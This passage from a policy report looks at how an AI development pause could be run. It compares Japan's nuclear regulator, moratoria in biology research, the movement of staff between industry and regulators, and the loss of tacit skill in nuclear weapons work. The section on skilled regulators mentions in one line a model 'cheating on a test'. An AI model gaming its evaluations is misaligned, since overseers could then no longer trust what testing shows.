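Japan did gain a regulator that could refuse plant operators. Investigators had blamed the accident partly on collusion between TEPCO and the safety authorities, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has since banned TEPCO from running a plant and refused to approve another company's reactor. But a long review can still miss deception. In January 2026, more than a decade after Chubu Electric first applied to restart its Hamaoka plant, it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data. The NRA announced in July that Chubu had also tried to hide evidence from its investigators, and the company withdrew its application in September, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), a chronology on the website Nippon.com.

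### Why political support lasted

Later American governments undid part of the drilling reform, but the NRA has kept its independence for fourteen years, even as Japan's governments have become steadily more supportive of nuclear power. In February 2025 the cabinet dropped its goal of reducing dependence on nuclear power and set a target for it to supply 20 percent of the country's electricity by fiscal 2040, about twice the current share.

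Both main political camps helped to design the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The Liberal Democratic Party pressed for the more independent version of the law while in opposition in 2012, and it returned to power three months after the NRA opened. The AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States, by contrast, each began as the project of one government.

Supporters of nuclear power also needed the NRA. Governors and residents had little reason to trust the industry or the ministry that promoted it, so a restart required approval from a body they might trust. A government that weakened the NRA would have made restarts harder. AI companies don't need a governor's consent to train a model, so politicians who favoured the industry would have less reason to protect the regulator during a pause, unless the law required the regulator's approval before development could resume.

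Public fear has not faded much either. In a survey that Niigata prefecture published in October 2025, 60 percent of residents thought the conditions for restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had not been met, and nearly 70 percent worried about TEPCO running it.

Some people think the NRA is becoming less independent. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that the number of staff on loan from private companies has risen significantly since 2012. Some come from companies the NRA regulates and work in its licensing departments. They are not allowed to handle their own employer's applications, and CNIC accepts that they are a small share of the total. They also bring recent industry experience, which the NRA has struggled to recruit in other ways.

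## Research moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Unlike Japan's shutdown, which stopped machines that engineers had run for decades, an AI pause would stop research into things nobody has made before. Two halts in biology did the same. In July 1974 a group of American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Official rules followed 23 months later. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, meaning work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. That pause lasted 38 months, and the government halted such work again in May 2025.

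### From a letter to guidelines

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and let the bacteria multiply it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected.

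In the 1974 letter, published in *Science*, Berg and ten others asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. No law backed the request, but laboratories seem to have complied.

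In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, which made agreement easier. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they and their universities could be liable if someone fell ill from the research. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next morning. It allowed most of the work to resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, but kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

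NIH's new committee held its first meeting the following day. Critics thought an early draft of its guidelines was too lax, so the committee wrote a stricter one. NIH's director then held a public hearing before issuing the final version in June 1976. Most researchers stopped for about seven months and then worked under provisional rules for another sixteen.

### How graded containment worked

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and three levels of biological containment, which uses weakened organisms that would probably die if they got out.

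| Level | Main requirement in 1976 |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments and care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air flowing inward, and safety cabinets for risky steps |
| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, filtered air and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | A weakened strain in which at most one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory |
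| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people |

Researchers looked up the combination of room and bacteria that their experiment required. Copying random pieces of primate DNA required either P4 rooms with EK2 bacteria or P3 rooms with EK3 bacteria, because primate cells were the most likely to carry viruses that infect humans. A laboratory could make up for less secure rooms by using weaker bacteria. No EK2 strain existed at first, and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took about a year to make one, much longer than people at Asilomar had expected.

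At first, almost all the advisory committee's members were scientists in relevant fields, and some of them wanted to do the experiments themselves. NIH soon added members from outside science. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee of its own researchers and safety specialists to check that the laboratory and the staff's training met the required level. From 1978, at least a fifth of each biosafety committee's members had to come from outside the university.

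NIH already had most of what a regulator needs, so it had to add little. It paid for much of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. The scientists who already reviewed its grant applications also checked the proposed containment. Universities paid for the local committees, and laboratories that handled dangerous microbes already used the physical precautions. Critics objected that NIH was promoting the research it regulated, as they had objected when the Atomic Energy Commission did the same with reactors.

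The guidelines did not legally bind private companies, though companies generally said they would follow them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to close this gap, but none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop the riskier experiments for three months, extended the halt to seven months, and let the work go ahead in 1977 after a panel of residents had studied it.

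The early rules proved stricter than the danger required. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and eventually exempted most experiments. Starting with strict rules made this easy, because NIH could lift restrictions as reassuring evidence accumulated. But researchers could gather much of that evidence only after work had resumed.

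The system has lasted half a century. Institutions with NIH support must still follow the guidelines as a condition of their grants and register their biosafety committees (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments considered what to do. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the voluntary halt lasted a year, until January 2013.

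The government's pause followed a series of laboratory mistakes in the summer of 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy.

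NIH first told 21 projects to stop and later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work involved adapting the virus to infect mice so that scientists could test treatments. The original description of the halt evidently covered research that officials did not mean to stop.

The National Academies held public meetings on gain-of-function research in December 2014 and March 2016. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk and benefit analysis of about a thousand pages, and a philosopher wrote a paper on the ethics. In May 2016 a federal advisory board on biosecurity concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance for departments based on this advice in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework that December. The last nineteen months of the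 process were spent turning the board's advice into a procedure, and the president changed during that time.

Under the framework, an agency such as NIH had to refer a proposal to an HHS committee if the agency could reasonably expect the work to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The committee weighed the risks, the benefits and any safer alternatives, then advised the agency on whether to fund the work. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's panel of scientists, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

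The committee reviewed only three or four projects in its first five years. Few laboratories do such work, so the low number is not necessarily a failure. But the committee could review only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and in 2023 GAO found that HHS had not clearly defined "reasonably anticipated", so officials could not be sure they were referring every project they should. The committee also kept its members' names and deliberations secret, so outsiders could not check its judgement.

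The Covid-19 pandemic made these weaknesses a political issue. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity board wanted reviews to cover pathogens with a low fatality rate, since Covid had caused enormous harm despite its low rate. A broader policy followed in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the American mix of laws, policies and guidelines was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world.

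### The order of May 2025 and its missed deadline

President Trump replaced the 2024 policy by executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect and after universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House's science office 120 days to produce a new policy. In the meantime, it was unclear which of the older rules still applied (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

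NIH could stop work much faster than the White House could write rules for it. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research (*Implementation Update*). A notice of 18 June gave institutions until 30 June to search all their NIH projects for anything that might qualify (Elliott 2025). Forty projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is surprising that it made up so much of a list of potential pandemic threats. NTI, a security non-profit, had warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order did not define the work well and that officials needed to move quickly.

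The White House missed the 2 September 2025 deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. He criticizes gain-of-function research and wanted the restrictions, so he had no motive to excuse or prolong the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce such an outcome needs review by a new independent body. Universities that break the rules can lose their current funding and any new federal money for life sciences for up to five years. A temporary suspension has therefore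 become a permanent ban for some experiments, the outcome Barnett feared from an AI pause.

Even this policy did not end the halt, which continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy allows 90 days to set up the body, but it sets the deadline for the guidance at 180 days in one section and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the guidance as pending and the projects as paused. It is unclear whether NIH met its deadline the next day, but by then the halt had lasted more than eighteen months.

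The review body could receive many applications as soon as it opens. If all 40 paused projects applied, it would have about ten times as many cases as the previous committee handled in several years, and the policy asks it to decide each within 90 days where practicable. Scientists also disagree about what it will approve. Lipsitch, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

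### Why one halt produced rules sooner

In 1974 few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and many of the leading ones sent someone to Asilomar, so the group was small enough to settle the main points at one meeting. Small numbers can't explain the difference between the two pauses alone, because the gain-of-function community was even smaller, with only 21 projects affected at first. Many biologists were also waiting to use recombinant DNA, and they wanted rules so that they could start. Hardly anyone outside a few virology laboratories lost much during the long gain-of-function pause.

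Scientists in the 1970s disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA was, and several thought the concern was absurd. But they mostly agreed that containment would deal with any danger, so they argued about how much containment each experiment needed. The 2014 debate over gain-of-function research was about whether some experiments should happen at all. Supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. Opponents thought a single leak could start one, and that publishing the methods could help someone start one deliberately, which containment would not prevent. More time did little to resolve the disagreement, because the two sides valued the same experiments very differently.

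Control through funding made all of these halts easy to enforce, but it largely left out private research. The 2026 policy extends this control by requiring federally funded institutions to report risky work that others pay for. Governments could not copy this for frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of it. They would need another way to stop a company, such as a licensing law or control over its supply of chips.

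The biggest difference between the two moratoria was probably who had to act before work could resume. In 1975 the provisional rules were written largely by the people who had stopped work, and they could lift most of the halt themselves. After 2014 researchers had to wait for an advisory board, the White House and a department, none of which lost anything by taking another year. The 1975 approach was faster, but it let researchers decide how much risk other people should bear. AI companies would have the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake, if they wrote the terms on which they could resume.

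### Ending on a date or ending on a condition

A halt can end on a fixed date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 AI letter, or once a rule or agency is in place, as in the bill from Sanders and Casar. If the regulator is late, a fixed date exposes the public to work resuming without the planned oversight, while the second approach makes developers wait longer.

If a pause ends on a fixed date, the work resumes whether or not the rules are ready. Officials who want rules have to hurry, while companies that don't want them can object to every draft and wait. If the pause ends only when a condition is met, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, companies want the rules quickly and opponents of the work gain from delay, while officials lose little by being slow. The 2025 order tried to fix this by giving the government a deadline, but the deadline had little force because missing it only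 prolonged a halt that the administration had ordered.

Moratoria also don't always end on their planned dates. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, Cambridge's three-month moratorium lasted seven months, and the drilling moratorium ended early. Still, each deadline forced someone to decide publicly whether to continue. The 2014 pause had no such deadline and lasted more than three years without anyone having to renew it.

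The condition for ending a pause can also be met without the government gaining the capacity it needs. The 2014 pause ended once a policy had been written, although nobody had shown that agencies could recognise the projects it covered. If an AI pause ended when a licensing law passed, the regulator might still have no engineers. Requiring the regulator to show first that it can carry out an inspection would tie the end of the pause to capacity, but it would also give opponents more to obstruct.

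A legislature could combine the two by setting an expiry date and requiring a fresh vote to extend the halt. It could also copy Asilomar and allow lower-risk work to resume under strict provisional rules while officials wrote permanent ones. Biologists could do this because they were able to rank experiments by the organisms involved and choose precautions to match. AI developers can rank training runs by computing power, but that is a much poorer guide to a model's capabilities, and they have no equivalent of a bacterium that reliably dies outside the laboratory.

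## Where skilled staff go when an industry slows

A pause might on its own ease the regulators' hiring problem, because governments could recruit engineers who had less to do once AI companies stopped training new models. The fall in oil prices after 2014 apparently helped American drilling regulators fill vacancies this way. Finance offers a better test, because economists have followed thousands of careers there through several booms and slumps.

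### Bankers and bank regulators

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked at some point for an American bank regulator. They traced each person's career year by year from 1988 to 2013 and compared moves between regulators and private employers with the state of the economy.

On balance, people moved into regulation during recessions and out of it in good times. In the recessions before the 2008 financial crisis, the net inflow was mostly due to fewer regulators leaving. Around a recession, the share of people leaving for private employers each year fell by about 1.35 percentage points, while the share arriving rose by only about 0.15. Arrivals became important only after the crisis, probably because new banking laws gave the agencies more work and more posts to fill.

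A slump in private hiring therefore mainly helps an agency keep the staff it already has. That helps a regulator with thousands of employees a lot but does little for a new AI body with thirty. The study also can't show what share of unemployed bankers became regulators, because its main sample includes only people who worked as regulators at some point.

Staff with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree left regulation about two years sooner than their colleagues, a big difference when the median stay was six years. Stays also became shorter over time. About 88 percent of those who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined in 2008.

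In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) assume that many people would accept lower pay to be regulators rather than bankers, because they like public service or expect to learn a lot. Their explanation does not depend on regulators being poor employers.

In the model's example, a highly skilled worker is worth $600,000 a year to a bank and a less skilled one $300,000, and competition between banks pushes pay up to those amounts. Both workers would take $150,000 less to work in regulation, so the regulator can hire the highly skilled worker for $450,000 or the less skilled one for $150,000. Because the better worker is only twice as good but would be paid three times as much, the regulator hires less skilled people, and a bigger budget gets it more of them. The model also predicts that banks will draw the most skilled regulators away during a boom.

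Judging by the same numbers, a slump would have to be severe to reverse this. If the regulator can pay only $150,000, it can't hire the highly skilled worker until her pay at the bank has fallen by half.

The example assumes that two less skilled people can do the work of one highly skilled person. This may be true of checking a bank's records, but it is doubtful for AI testing. If only a very good researcher would notice that a model was cheating on a test, hiring two average researchers instead would not help, and the higher salary could be worth paying. People also differ in how much pay they will give up. Some recruits to the British AI institute left multimillion-dollar packages for jobs paying at most £145,000, so a regulator can get a few excellent people cheaply, though perhaps not enough to run a licensing system.

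### Specialists hired after the 2008 crisis

American financial regulators recruited quickly after 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, employed 4,532 people at the end of 2007. According to a case study by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, the FDIC's division for failed banks grew from 227 people in 2008 to more than 2,100 in 2010. The agency also took on nearly 500 people to help examine banks that were still open.

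Most of the division's staff were on temporary contracts, and many had done similar work in earlier downturns. American Banker's *FDIC Aims to Stay Focused as It Moves Beyond Crisis* reports that the FDIC and a sister agency had 23,000 workers at the height of an earlier wave of bank failures and had cut that number to about 4,500 by 2006. Thousands of people therefore already knew how to close a bank. Frontier AI regulation is too new to have so many former staff.

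The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, needed people who understood complicated investments. In 2009 it set up a programme to recruit industry veterans as examiners. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Adds 130 Examiners for ‘Priority’ Areas* (2012), the SEC's examination office hired 130 people in eighteen months, with expertise in areas such as hedge funds and derivatives. This was about seven a month, more than twice the rate at which Britain's AI institute has added technical staff. Marc Wyatt, who joined through the programme in 2012, later led the office, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*.

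The financial crisis put bankers out of work at the same time as it gave politicians a strong reason to expand the regulators, but an AI pause might not have either effect.

### The US Tech Force

Technology companies laid off large numbers of people in 2022 and 2023, and public bodies ran recruitment drives aimed at those workers. In December 2025, the Trump administration began Tech Force, another attempt to bring technology workers into government. It offers two-year jobs in federal agencies, mostly to early-career engineers and data specialists, with salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). Its first target was about 1,000 people.

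| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| January | More than 35,000 people have expressed interest |
| April | Just over 700 vetted candidates offered to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom about 10 have started work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| November | About 500 at work |

The January figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), and the latest from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The programme took eleven months to reach half its target, even though 35 people expressed interest for every place. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs it, still expects to meet the target.

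The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that the central office finds and assesses candidates, but each agency has to hire and pay them. At the Department of Energy, this left good applicants without jobs to go to. FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills* reports that a manager there wanted ten developers but was looking for two people because her budget was tight. More than 100 people had applied for one post and about 175 for the other. She couldn't fill either post until a certified specialist approved the job descriptions.

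Other officials complained about slow onboarding and the legal preference for military veterans, which one official thought made technical hiring harder. A pause that made more engineers available would not remove these obstacles.

More than 16,500 people in federal IT jobs had left since President Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. Tech Force's 500 engineers amount to about 3 percent of that number, and most will modernise software and data systems, not test frontier models. The first two-year terms won't end until 2028, so it is too early to know how many recruits will stay.

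### Why AI companies might keep their engineers

An AI company could keep selling its existing models during a pause on new ones, so its income would not necessarily fall. It could also move its engineers to other work. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. That autumn, the company delayed pre-training of its next model to improve security and alignment.

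These are among the skills that regulators need most. A pause meant to make AI safer could therefore increase companies' demand for the people governments hope to recruit. Companies that expected to resume soon would also want their training specialists to be ready.

A long pause with no clear end could reduce the value of employees' shares well before it reduced their salaries, because investors value AI companies partly for models they have not built yet. Some researchers would also get bored and leave, though not necessarily for government.

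Shares matter because many technology companies pay partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments as long as the employee stays. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and has eight quarterly instalments of $100,000 still to vest. She is considering two years in government at $200,000 a year, the top Tech Force salary. The other figures are invented.

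| Choice | Salary over two years | Shares over two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the company | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1.4 million |
| Resign and join the government | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Take unpaid leave while the shares keep vesting | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1.2 million |

Resigning costs her $1 million, of which $800,000 is lost shares. If a pause halved the value of the shares, resigning would still cost her $600,000. Both figures understate the cost because they leave out any new shares she would receive by staying. Raising the government salary by $50,000 would recover only a tenth of the $1 million, so the rules on shares matter more than a modest pay rise.

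### Conflicts of interest

American law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and separately bars anyone else from paying them for their government work. An employee with shares in a company can usually comply with the first rule by selling them (divestment) or by staying out of decisions that affect the company (recusal), but cannot sell shares that have not vested.

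The second rule worried Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, because vesting shares could look like outside pay. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he called this an "existential challenge" for Tech Force, since nearly everyone he wanted to recruit from industry had such shares. In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* that shares earned before government service can generally keep vesting during it, because the company granted them for earlier work.

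The opinion depends on conditions that an AI regulator would struggle to meet. The company must be large and publicly traded, with many customers. The employee must be fairly junior, work on separate technology projects, not make policy, and be recused from anything affecting the company. The opinion expressly excludes employees of start-ups.

These rules would pose little difficulty for an OpenAI engineer on leave who repaired the Energy Department's software. At an AI regulator, she could not test OpenAI's models and probably could not help write licensing rules that would apply to OpenAI. Testing a competitor's model would also be awkward, because blocking it could make her OpenAI shares more valuable, and the competitor would be unlikely to want an OpenAI employee studying its unreleased work.

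Ethics experts already doubt the Tech Force arrangement. Cynthia Brown, a lawyer at a watchdog organisation, asked in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) why the government was replacing its former workforce with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". Kupor thinks the benefit of mixing public and private experience is worth the trouble.

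A regulator could avoid most of these conflicts by hiring people who have left their companies completely and compensating them for the shares they lose. For thirty engineers like the one in the example, this would cost $24 million over two years. Congress gives the US centre for testing AI models $20 million for all its work over the same period. The centre would also have to explain to voters why it was paying each recruit $800,000 on top of a salary.

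### Borrowed staff and an AI reserve

Governments can also borrow people for a few months without trying to match industry pay for years. In its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, examined how the United States could do this in an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent spreading across computer networks. It found three main legal routes, each with a serious drawback:

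- Secondments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with the person's employer, but exclude for-profit companies, which employ much of the relevant talent.
- Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Appointments under a hiring exception called Schedule A allow a wider range of work, but don't let the government and the employer share the cost.

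Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Someone who applied on the first day of a six-month pause might not be cleared until after it ended. The institute thinks the rules on past drug use, like the citizenship requirement, may keep out some experts.

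The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would check and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together regularly, and call them up in a crisis. Reservists would receive pay and job protection similar to what military reservists get. The institute also suggests keeping some contractors on retainer so they can start at once.

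A pause would be a good time to set this up, because employers under less pressure to release new models could more easily spare people for training. Borrowing those people would be harder in an emergency after development resumed, when companies would want them for their own response. The institute expects some employers to resist.

A reserve could not run a licensing system, though. Licensing requires people who follow the same companies for years, and reservists who hold shares in those companies would face the same conflicts of interest as other borrowed staff.

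### Capture or exclusion

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. It can be encouraged when the regulator hires from that industry or when its staff hope to work there later. From 2001 to 2010, more than 400 former SEC employees filed almost 2,000 notices that they planned to represent an employer or client before the agency, according to POGO (2013), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The real number of contacts was probably higher, because former staff had to file only in their first two years after leaving.

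Moving to industry does not prove that someone was a lenient regulator. Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more bank examiners left for private employers when their agency was being strict, and many more people joined the agency. If examiners went easy on banks to win jobs, fewer should have left in those periods. The researchers think people may join to learn the rules and later sell that knowledge, which would give regulators a reason to make rules too complicated. They also warn that their data can't rule out favours in individual cases.

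Companies may well want former regulators' expertise. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, especially one from an agency that monitors such risk directly. They also found that firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent more than the rest of the industry when they announced these appointments, which could reflect better management or the value of good connections.

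The finance evidence probably understates the risk that AI testers will go easy on companies they might later work for. The United States has thousands of banks, so an examiner who annoys one can still work for many others, while an AI tester may have only five or six possible employers among the frontier companies.

But strict bans would also do more harm in AI. After the financial crisis, Sheila Bair, who had led the FDIC, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that Lucca and his co-authors caution that limiting movement could make it harder for regulators to attract able people. A lifetime ban would be especially discouraging in AI, because a tester who had examined every frontier company could never work for any of them.

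For testing, excluding insiders looks more harmful than risking capture. A biased tester can do damage, but colleagues can repeat the test and compare results. An agency where nobody has trained a frontier model may not know what to test. Decisions to license or block a model are harder to check because they depend on judgement, so people who still hold shares in a frontier company should not make them. Former company staff could do the testing under a temporary ban on returning to the companies they had examined. In normal times, companies would release several new models during even a one-year ban, so a tester's inside knowledge would be much less useful by the end. During a pause that knowledge would stay current for longer, so the ban might need to last until some time after development resumed.

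## Keeping and building expertise when a technology stands still

A regulator that hires good testers also has to maintain their skills, which may be hard during a pause, when no new models arrive. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since the last US nuclear test, on 23 September 1992. In a Los Alamos paper, Martz (2014) writes that designers lost the most important tool they had used for fifty years. Their job also changed from designing new weapons to keeping the old ones working.

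### Skills that designers could not write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted new weapons would have to relearn much of the skill, even if it had kept every document.

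The early history of the bomb supports them. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, allowed for 18 scientists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In June 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, though part of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war.

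The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reports in his book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, that designers used computer programs of up to a million lines that still left out important physics. Designers thought a program was good if it predicted the energy of an explosion to within 25 percent. They relied on judgement for the rest, such as which approximations to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. One designer tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but could not.

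New designers learned mainly by working beside experienced ones. A physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

Some interviewees were campaigning against a test ban, so they had reason to stress how much they depended on tests. Judgement also mattered most for compact modern weapons, which designers had pushed close to the point of failure, and less for simpler weapons, which had more margin for error.

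### Overconfidence during an earlier halt

The United States had stopped nuclear testing once before, for about three years from 1958. Older staff told the researchers that designers came to rely on their computer programs more and trust them more, especially once some senior people had left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

When nuclear testing resumed after a three-year pause, the laboratories checked how ageing affected tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful. They found that they had severely underestimated the effect, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. The designers still knew how to design a bomb, but during the pause they had lost track of how much they did not know.

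### What replaced the tests

The second halt in nuclear testing has lasted more than thirty years. The laboratories have used faster computers and experiments on implosion, shock waves and laser fusion in place of tests. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists converting old two-dimensional programs, rereading data from tests in the 1950s and 1960s, and training recruits to maintain weapons that nobody could test. Design teams could be nervous about a change as small as a new glue in an ageing weapon.

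Scientists also wrote down what they could. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the laboratories were compiling an archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they feared that without it they would be unable to maintain the weapons in ten or twenty years. Ten years later, about 37 percent of workers with critical skills were at or near retirement age, but GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) judged the efforts to recruit and keep such workers generally effective. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) was still describing changes to how it teaches weapons work.

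All this is expensive. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and factories, received about $6.4 billion a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Replacing tests accounted for only part of that, but the total is 640 times what Congress gives the US centre for testing AI models.

The money did lead to some new understanding. In 2000, NNSA considered replacing a material in the W76 warhead with one that was cheaper and easier to make, but Los Alamos's simulations were not good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would work the same way. By 2007, without any new US nuclear tests, the simulations had improved enough to give scientists more confidence in the substitute, as GAO reported in 2009, and the laboratory planned to certify it by the end of that year.

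It is harder to judge whether the laboratories' confidence is justified. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, designers at Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, based their confidence on how well simulations matched experiments and how much the designers agreed with one another. But designers who learned from the same programs could agree and still be wrong.

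The refurbishment of the B61 bomb gives some reason for caution. NNSA managers assumed that computer modelling would be enough to design one component and that a physical test would then succeed. Some of the tests failed. The Air Force and reviewers at Livermore recommended delaying production and testing more, but NNSA went ahead to keep to its schedule. Senior figures at Los Alamos had feared something like this in 1993, when one predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

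### How NNSA forgot how to make Fogbank

NNSA wanted to replace a material in the W76 called Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. Factory staff had made it in the 1980s and kept few records. By 2000 almost all of those staff had retired or left, and NNSA had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks in refurbishing the warhead. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and develop the substitute as a backup. But the factory opened about a year late. NNSA also moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons, so work there stopped in 2003 and didn't resume until 2004. It dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because NNSA's managers were sure they could make Fogbank, having made it before.

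In March 2007 they found problems with the final batches. A crash programme failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The episode cost $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million for keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

The cause was apparently an impurity. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original Fogbank contained it but the new batches did not. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico on a Los Alamos article about the recovery, also points to an impurity. If the original workers did not know it mattered, even excellent records might have left it out.

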